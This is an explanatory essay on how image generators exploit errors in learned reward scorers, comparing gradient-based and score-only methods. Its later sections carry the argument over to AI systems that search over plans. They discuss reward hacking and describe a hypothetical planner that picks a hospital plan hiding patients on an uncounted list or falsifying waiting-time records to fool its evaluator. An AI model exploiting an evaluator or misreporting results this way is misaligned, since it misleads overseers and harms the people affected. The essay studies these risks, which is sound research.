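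Whether the search changes the pixels or the generator's starting noise matters much more than whether it uses gradients. Suppose the scorer's weights are the sum of the true aim and an error of equal length, and the generator's images vary ten times as much along the true aim as along the error. A search over the starting noise, with or without gradients, then gets about 1% of its gain in score from the error. A gradient step on the pixels gets half of its gain from the error, because it doesn't favor the directions in which the generator's images vary most.

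Real scorers are curved, and a gradient might lead into small regions of misleadingly high scores that random draws would miss. Only experiments can show how often this happens. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared generators whose pictures had all reached a LAION aesthetic score of about 7. AlignProp had used the predictor's gradient and DDPO only its scores, but both gave their pictures much the same style, background and sunlight.

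TDPO-R, the group's own score-only method, produced more varied pictures. It trains a small network on the scorer's image features to give each denoising step its own reward, and regularly resets the most active parts of that network.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues consider reinforcement learning somewhat less prone to over-optimization than reward-gradient methods. But when they ran DDPO with 100 generator updates per round instead of two, the score rose faster and over-optimization got worse, as measured with scorers outside the reward. Neither version used gradients from the scorer, so gradient access can't explain the difference.

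A study from August 2026 compares seven score-only methods at nearly equal scores. Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with each method until its LAION aesthetic score was close to 6.0, then measured the images in other ways. FID here is apparently the distance from the original generator's images, since that generator has no FID of its own. Diversity is the average visual difference between images:

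| Method | Aesthetic score | FID | ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 5.514 | – | 0.916 | 0.646 |
| SGPO | 5.967 | 49.4 | 0.998 | 0.653 |
| B2DiffusionRL | 6.029 | 53.3 | 0.965 | 0.647 |
| DPOK | 5.959 | 63.3 | 0.793 | 0.643 |
| D3PO | 5.970 | 72.4 | 0.829 | 0.640 |
| DenseReward | 6.011 | 74.3 | 0.723 | 0.548 |
| DDPO | 6.004 | 95.2 | 0.897 | 0.601 |
| TDPO | 6.072 | 101.4 | 0.676 | 0.517 |

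SGPO, the group's own method, rewards the generator for different things at different stages of denoising and uses the aesthetic score only in the middle stage. The worst method's FID was twice the best method's, although none of the seven had the scorer's gradient. TDPO, the basic version of TDPO-R, did worst here after doing well in its developers' tests, so the setup matters too.

Staying closer to the pretrained model doesn't always help. DPOK, which adds a KL penalty to policy-gradient training, had a much lower FID than DDPO but also a lower ImageReward score.

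Shen and colleagues' work on FLUX.1-dev gives the most direct comparison between methods that use the scorer's gradient and methods that don't. ReFL and DRaFT-LV, which use it, ended with almost the same HPSv2.1 score as DanceGRPO, which doesn't, and annotators gave the top overall rating to a similar share of images from each. Methods that use the gradient can still differ from one another at equal scores. SERF's images were more varied than DRaFT-LV's at the same PickScore.

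That result is no evidence that gradients produce worse images at equal scores. But the HPSv2.1 scores had risen by less than 0.01, so the methods might still differ under stronger optimization. The Pinterest comparison between DRaFT and reinforcement learning suggests that gradients do produce worse images, but differences in training could explain that, so the second claim remains unproven.

### Which errors each search finds

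In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a theoretical paper about language models, Wahi (2026) distinguishes the behavior a method could produce from the behavior its search finds. If DRaFT and DDPO train the same weights in the same generator, any bad behavior that one could produce is also possible for the other. Gradient access can then affect only which of these behaviors the search finds before it stops.

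The collapse that Clark and colleagues observed with DRaFT can also happen without access to the scorer's gradient. Deng and colleagues used DDPO without a KL penalty to train Stable Diffusion on 45 animal names, with the LAION predictor scoring the images. After 250 rounds of 512 images each, the generator made similar images regardless of the animal named. PRDP also used only scores, but with a KL penalty, and its images became more attractive while still matching their prompts. The penalty probably explains most of that difference, though PRDP and DDPO also train the generator differently.

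*Do Less, Achieve More* (2026) also says that diffusion models trained with reinforcement learning often exploit loopholes in the reward model, and it describes the loss of variety as one of the most serious effects.

Fine adversarial patterns are harder to find without gradients, because each pixel contributes so little to the score that a random trial could easily miss its effect. By contrast, a generator can drift toward one popular picture through a series of visible changes that each raise the score.

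Ye, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Evolution Search*, blame gradients for such patterns. Their method, SES, searches over the starting noise without a gradient:

1. Split the noise into a coarse part and fine detail, and freeze the detail.
2. Draw ten versions of the coarse part, generate a complete image from each and score it.
3. Keep the five best versions found so far and draw the next ten from a distribution fitted to them.
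4. Repeat until the search has scored 200 images.

For SDXL at its usual resolution, this reduces the search from 65,536 numbers to 256.

In their appendix, Ye and colleagues use DNO, the gradient method that adjusts the noise, to optimize PickScore. On four sample prompts, the average score rose from 22.7 to 25.2 in ten steps and to 26.0 in thirty. On a larger, different set of prompts, SES raised the score from 21.2 to 24.0 with 200 images, and best-of-200 reached 23.8. Ten gradient steps gained about as much as taking the best of 200 random draws, which fits the claim about speed. As DNO continued, unnatural noise appeared in textured areas and the pictures eventually broke down.

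Unlike DNO, SES uses no gradient and can't change fine detail. Ye and colleagues mainly credit the restriction on detail, arguing that scorers are too sensitive to high-frequency features and that freezing the fine part of the noise keeps the search away from them. A gradient method limited to the same 256 numbers would have the same protection, but they didn't test one.

Their other experiments change the searched part of the noise and the search method separately. These results are LAION aesthetic scores on SDXL after 200 images:

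| Part of the noise searched | Search method | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse part | SES | 6.49 |
| Coarse part | Random draws | 6.28 |
| All of it | SES without the restriction | 5.96 |
| Fine detail only | The same search | 5.84 |
| Random directions, as many as in the coarse part | The same search | 5.66 |

Both parts of SES help raise the score. But none of these searches used a gradient, and the scores don't show how much damage each search did, so the table doesn't explain DNO's noise.

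Ye and colleagues also optimized images for one scorer at a time and rated them with four others. SES generally did better than its competitors on the other scorers, which suggests that its gains were not specific to one scorer. They left DNO out of their main comparisons because they considered its image quality too unstable. The evidence that SES avoids exploitation better than DNO is therefore mainly sample pictures.

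Their theory does suggest how a gradient could find errors that another search misses. Under simplifying assumptions, the effect of a change in the starting noise on the finished image is proportional to

f^(−β/2),

where f is the spatial frequency of the change and β describes how quickly the strength of an image's frequencies falls off. Ye and colleagues measured β as about 1.29 for SDXL's latents. A change at 16 times the frequency then has about a sixth of the effect. A search with 200 images can't measure thousands of such weak effects, but a gradient adds them all up. DNO can also adjust noise that the sampler adds late in denoising, when fine detail forms.

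This makes the third claim plausible for fine patterns when the number of queries is small. It doesn't hold for every fine pattern, since an evolutionary algorithm using only AlexNet's scores produced images of static that fooled the network. The claim fails for the visible habits that generators learn, such as extra objects, garish color and near-identical pictures, because training on scores alone readily produces them.

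### What withholding the gradient would achieve

A developer could keep the scorer's gradient out of training by switching from DRaFT to reinforcement learning, but would still need other limits. According to *GARDO* (2025), fine-tuning image generators is highly susceptible to reward hacking whether the reward is a learned model or a fixed rule.

Withholding the gradient doesn't correct the scorer's errors, so the generator can still exploit them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists three things to control: the strength of optimization, the regions the search can reach and the stability of the reward. Withholding the gradient usually weakens optimization for the same number of evaluations, but it doesn't change which regions the search can reach or make the scorer's ratings more reliable.

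Outsiders who can submit images can also get around the restriction by estimating a gradient from queries, using one from a related scorer, or training a substitute as VARD does. A small search can work even when the judge supplies no gradient. Ye and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-30B, a vision-language model, to rate pictures from the viewpoint of a photographer, an artist, a researcher or a designer. With 200 evaluations, SES removed background clutter for the researcher and strengthened light and shadow for the photographer. Both changes followed the instructions, so this was not exploitation, but a search could exploit a judge's error with equally few queries.

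Withholding the gradient can still slow an attack and increase the number of queries it needs. Combined with a strict limit on queries, it could block searches for patterns that depend on many tiny changes. These restrictions would do less against an error that shows up in ordinary generated images, which best-of-n can find with a few dozen queries. The fourth claim is therefore true only in a weak sense, because a search with enough queries can succeed without the gradient.

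### An experiment that would isolate the gradient

None of these comparisons keeps the scorer, the search space, the distance moved and the score equal while changing only access to the gradient. The coarse part of SDXL's starting noise is a good place to try, because 256 numbers are few enough for a score-only search to reach high scores:

1. Choose one scorer and one set of prompts, and start both searches from the same noise.
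2. Search the coarse noise by gradient ascent, then by SES, with the same penalty for moving away from the original images.
3. Repeat with several penalty strengths and save images throughout each run.
4. Find sets of images from the two methods that match in score and in distance from the original generator's images.
5. Ask people who don't know the method to compare the matched images for quality, prompt match and variety.
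6. Do the same with all 65,536 numbers.

Runs at several penalty strengths are necessary because a single run may reach the right score at the wrong distance. Matching distance alone wouldn't be enough either. Wahi shows that distance can't rank methods by how vulnerable they are, since the scorer may be seriously wrong near the starting point and accurate farther away.

If gradient access is harmful in itself, people should prefer the SES images in both spaces. If the search space causes the harm, people should like the two methods' images equally within each space, but like both less when the search covers all the noise. If gradients mainly help to find fine patterns, people should prefer the SES images only in the larger space. SES might not reach the same scores as the gradient method in that space, in which case the comparison would have to use lower scores.

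A third search could estimate the gradient from scores. In the small space, this takes 257 images per step, one at the current point and one for each of the 256 numbers. If the estimates are accurate, this search follows almost the same path as the one with the true gradient and ends with almost the same pictures. Gradient access therefore makes almost no difference to the result when there are enough queries, so the experiment would measure what a gradient adds when queries are limited.

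The design could also directly test whether the two kinds of search find the same errors. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) takes this approach with scorers that grade a language model's reasoning. It looks for weaknesses with deliberate changes and targeted optimization, then trains a model by ordinary reinforcement learning and tracks both the model's score and its share of correct answers. For images, a researcher could use gradients to collect patterns that a scorer overrates, then check whether they also appear in the output of a generator trained only on that scorer's scores.

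An easier test for fine-tuning would repeat the Pinterest comparison with fewer differences between the methods. DRaFT would use the pretraining loss and the same batch size as reinforcement learning, and all the methods would train the same weights. People would then compare images from DRaFT, ReFL and reinforcement learning, taken when each method first reached an ImageReward score of 0.8.

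## What the image cases imply for systems that search over plans

An AI system can choose a plan much as best-of-n chooses an image. It generates candidate plans, uses a learned evaluator to predict how good the results of each would be, and carries out the one with the highest score. Some AI safety researchers argue that such a system will tend to pick plans that exploit the evaluator's errors, just as gradient ascent on pixels produces static that a classifier labels "bell pepper". The image cases support part of this argument, but plans differ from pixels in ways that weaken it in some respects and strengthen it in others.

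### The argument from adversarial inputs

Suppose a hospital asks an AI system for a plan to shorten waiting times. The evaluator is a network trained on past plans and experts' ratings of them. Most of its ratings are sensible, but it overrates a plan that moves patients to a list the statistics don't count. A system that considers three plans will probably not find it, but one that searches millions of plans for the highest score probably will, and will then choose it because of the evaluator's error.

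Statisticians and decision theorists call the milder form of this problem the *optimizer's curse*. Anyone who picks the option with the highest of many noisy estimates should expect it to be worth less than its estimate, because the highest estimate is usually high partly by luck. Suppose the true values of plans and the evaluator's errors both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of a million plans then has a score of about 6.9, and its true value is on average half that, or about 3.4 standard deviations above the average plan. That is still excellent, so searching harder helps in this case.

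Searching harder becomes harmful when very large errors in the evaluator's scores are more common than very large true values. The usual statistical remedy is to discount high scores, especially for the kinds of plans whose scores are least reliable. This works if the evaluator's estimates of its own reliability are accurate, but a wide enough search will also find plans for which those estimates are wrong.

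Proponents of the argument think a better evaluator won't solve the problem, since a more capable planner can also work out how the evaluator reaches its scores and design plans that exploit its weaknesses. They also don't think a simple goal, such as planting flowers, is much safer than a complicated one, because the search looks for plans that score well, whether or not they get flowers planted. They make an exception for evaluators that approve only a short list of plans written in advance, and they worry much less when a system has only a few possible actions.

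One proposed alternative is to train a system to pursue a goal directly, such as shorter waits, instead of high ratings for its plans. The system would still compare plans and sometimes misjudge them. But a plan that only looked good would not shorten waits, so the system would have no reason to search for one.

Critics reply that this alternative moves the difficulty to training. A developer who can't build an error-free evaluator may not be able to instill an error-free goal either, and the system might end up pursuing short recorded waits instead of short actual ones. Critics also object to comparing a realistic evaluator with a perfectly instilled goal. Proponents answer that the goal doesn't have to be perfect, because a system with roughly the right goal isn't searching for the places where that goal is wrong. The image cases can't settle this central disagreement, because image generators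 have no goals of their own to compare with a scorer's.

Reward-gradient fine-tuning shows that exploitation doesn't require a system that aims at high scores. A generator trained with DRaFT doesn't use the scorer after training, yet its outputs can collapse into near-copies of one picture. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) treats the two routes separately. A main system is more likely to exploit a learned helper if the helper supplies its training signal, or if the main system understands its own situation. It is less likely to do so if its goal is largely independent of the helper's output, as when the helper is a tool that inspects the system's internal workings.

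### Good faces without a definition of a face

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) uses image generators to argue against the claim that human values are fragile. According to that claim, an AI system whose values lacked one component, such as the dislike of boredom, could create a future that people would find worthless. Grace replies that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose no longer looks like a normal face, yet generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. Grace shows eight generated faces, not specially selected, and recalls only one failure, a face made of neon green goo.

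A person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. A network that learns from many examples doesn't work from such a list. Grace suggests that if AI learned values as well as it has learned faces, it might carry them out better than Grace does.

Critics answered that the GAN generator behind those pictures samples faces and doesn't maximize anything when it runs. The closer counterpart of a plan evaluator is the GAN's discriminator, the network trained alongside the generator to score how real an image looks. They predicted that, of all possible images, the one the discriminator scores highest would look horrifying. They offered no such image, but feature visualization results make the prediction plausible for an ordinary network with no image prior.

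Defenders of the analogy replied that nobody generates faces that way, and that setting a generator's starting noise to zero, its most probable value, gives a normal face. The critics responded that a sampler only imitates its examples. A system that samples from human plans will produce plans of human quality, and anyone who wants better ones has to select for quality, which brings back the evaluator and its errors.

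The image experiments fall between these positions. People usually preferred ReNO's images to the same generator's ordinary output, so selecting for a learned score can improve on plain sampling before it starts mainly exploiting the scorer's errors. However, those images only had to beat the average output of a mediocre generator, while the critics are concerned with plans better than any in the training data.

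The two sides also mean different things by a small error. Grace couldn't think of a slight difference from human values that would be catastrophic. If an evaluator's score is within ε of the true value for *every* plan, Grace's optimism is justified, because the plan with the highest score is at most 2ε worse than the best one. But training makes errors small on average over familiar examples. An evaluator can have a small average error and still greatly overrate a plan that falsifies the hospital's records, and a maximizer will choose that plan if it scores highest.

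### How hard the search selects

A simple example shows how much depends on the strength of selection. Suppose the scores of ordinary plans follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and one plan in a million is a disaster that the evaluator scores at 10. The chance of ending up with a disaster is then:

| How the system chooses | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|
| Takes one plan at random | 0.0001% |
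| Takes the best of 100 | 0.01% |
| Takes the best of 10 million | 99.995% |
| Samples from the reward-tilted distribution, λ = 1 | 1.3% |
| Samples from the reward-tilted distribution, λ = 2 | 98.5% |

The evaluator is the same in every row. Doubling λ turns a small risk into near certainty, so a developer who tested the system at λ = 1 could easily misjudge what would happen at λ = 2.

*Quantilizing* is a proposal for keeping selection weak. The system picks at random from, say, the top 1% of plans by score, so no plan becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was in the original distribution. How well this protects against disasters depends on that distribution. Disasters start out rare if it consists of plans a careful person might write. If it contains every possible sequence of actions, most of the plans are useless, and those in the top 1% may not be safe.

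Grace notes that exact maximization is computationally intractable, so any physical system only approximates it. This gives limited protection, because best-of-10-million is also far from exhaustive and still almost always finds the disaster. The risk depends on how rare the bad plans are compared with how many plans the search effectively covers.

### Planning by gradient through a learned model

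Robotics offers the closest counterpart to optimizing an image. A *world model* is a network f that predicts the next state of the surroundings from the current state and an action: sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ). A *value function* V is a network that scores how promising a state is. Since both are differentiable, a planner can start with any sequence of T actions, predict where it leads, and adjust every action to raise V(s_{T+1}). The gradient for action t is

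∇V · F_T F_{T−1} ⋯ Fₜ₊₁ · Bₜ,

where each F is the matrix of derivatives of the next state with respect to the current one, and Bₜ does the same for the action. This is the same kind of product that made backpropagation through 50 denoising steps unreliable, and long plans can suffer from it in the same way.

The planner can exploit errors in either network. Suppose a command u moves a cart by u − 0.1u³, and the world model is a straight line fitted to commands between −1 and 1. The best fit is 0.94u, which is accurate over that range. If the planner has to move the cart as far to the right as possible with commands of up to 4, it chooses 4. The model predicts a move of 3.76 to the right, but the cart moves 2.4 to the left.

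Trying every command would give the same answer as following the gradient, so the error comes from letting the planner choose commands outside the range of the data. Capping commands at 1 fixes this, and the cart moves 0.9 against a predicted 0.94. Replanning after each step, a common precaution in robotics, wouldn't help by itself, because with the same model the planner would choose 4 again even after the cart had moved the wrong way. The planner also has to retrain the model on the cart's actual movement.

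*Diffusion planners* have an equivalent of an image prior, which they learn from recorded sequences of states and actions. They denoise an entire sequence at once, while the gradient of a value function guides it toward high scores. Users report informally, without measurements, that stronger guidance gives plans with higher predicted value that are less realistic. This resembles the trade-off in image guidance.

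Game-playing programs provide some evidence against a simple version of the argument. The strongest Go programs use a learned network to evaluate positions and search through many possible continuations, and more search generally makes them play better. But they have two advantages over the cart's planner. The rules of Go are known exactly, so the search never mispredicts what a move does to the board, and training games end in real wins and losses that correct the network.

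Even so, superhuman Go programs have serious weaknesses. Researchers froze one such program and used reinforcement learning to train an opponent that reliably beat it. The program was harder to exploit when it was given more search. Its search had coped well with its evaluator's errors in ordinary play, but an opponent trained to find those errors could still exploit them. Whether a planning system exploits its own evaluator's errors therefore depends largely on whether it behaves more like the program or the opponent.

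### Fewer dimensions and no small changes

Gradient ascent on an image's pixels can combine tiny effects from 150,528 coordinates. A 20-step plan for a robot arm with seven joints has only 140. For a linear score, the best of a million random steps would achieve about 40% of a gradient step's gain in the space of plans, compared with 1.25% in pixel space. In the space of plans, 141 queries would also recover the whole gradient. A gradient therefore adds less to a search over short physical plans, and such plans leave less room for a pattern made of many imperceptible changes.

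Plans written as text or code have no equivalent of changing a pixel by one brightness level, even though a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows more than 10²³⁰⁰ texts of 500 words. Replacing a word is visible and often changes the meaning, and changing one character of a program may stop it from running. A faint pattern spread across a whole plan is therefore harder to hide than one spread across an image.

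The evaluator that reads the text is still a differentiable network. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* observes that differentiability makes neural networks trainable but also leaves them open to adversarial inputs. An optimizer can use the gradient with respect to the word vectors to list promising word replacements, then try each one. This takes more work than gradient ascent on pixels and often produces gibberish, which a person or a simple filter could catch.

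The visible habits that image generators learned from scores alone may be a better comparison for text. Even without a gradient with respect to the text, a planner trained on a learned evaluator's ratings could come to write plans that sound confident, cite many figures and skip awkward details, if those features tend to raise the rating.

A capable planner can also find errors by reasoning about the evaluator, which pixel ascent cannot do. For example, it might notice that expert reviewers rarely check how a hospital defines its waiting list. Neither random sampling nor a local gradient would efficiently find a plan that exploits this. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* treats the risk of exploitation as depending partly on the main system's abilities, including the computing power it has for developing an exploit. The image cases may understate this danger because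 image optimizers cannot reason about the scorer.

### When the planner and the evaluator share what they know

An evaluator is easiest to exploit when the planner has information the evaluator lacks. Suppose a plan consists of a DNA sequence and an instruction to manufacture it. An evaluator given only the finished plan may be unable to determine what the sequence does, even if the planner selected it for a specific effect. Some defenders of learned evaluators therefore propose giving the evaluators access to the planner's reasoning as well, either by having them read it or by using tools that interpret the network's internal activations. If the tools worked, any information the planner had about the plan's effects would also be available to the evaluator.

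Building both from the same network does not guarantee this, although people did prefer classifier-free guidance to guidance by a separate CLIP. When Yang and colleagues built a scorer from an image generator, a copy of that generator still learned to exploit it.

A language model that writes a hospital plan and then grades it is also likely to miss the same consequence both times, because both steps use the same network. This would be an ordinary mistake rather than the result of an adversarial search, but an independent evaluator would have a better chance of catching it.

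### Whether people can see the mistake

Developers found most image-generation failures by looking at the pictures. An oversaturated sky or a third arm is obvious, and a bad image does little harm, so they could return to an earlier version of the generator, change the scorer and try again. People are also excellent judges of faces, so their judgment was a reliable standard in Grace's example.

People judge plans much less reliably than images. Two hospital plans may look equally sensible but have very different results years later. Experts' ratings of such plans contain errors, and an evaluator trained on the ratings will learn those errors as if they were correct. A plan that falsifies waiting-time records will pass inspection even afterward, because the reported waits will have fallen.

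Plans in plain language are easier to check than long lists of motor commands. *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* makes a case for optimism about systems that call a language model repeatedly and store their goals and plans as readable text. It argues that people can predict these systems' behavior from the systems' beliefs and desires, much as people predict one another's behavior. A supervisor could then read the hospital plan, notice the uncounted list and reject the plan before anyone acted on it.

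Readable text shows what a system proposes to do, but a reader still has to foresee the results. The language model that produces the text is a learned network, so its stated reasons may not fully explain its choice. And if developers train the system to produce plans that reviewers approve, the reviewers become the evaluator, and the system may learn to exploit their errors.

Correcting the evaluator also takes time and depends on whether the damage can be undone. A hospital can try a plan in one department for a month, compare the records with what patients report, and retrain the evaluator on the difference. It can't do that with a plan whose first step is irreversible, so the evaluator has to be right about such a plan before anyone has seen the result.
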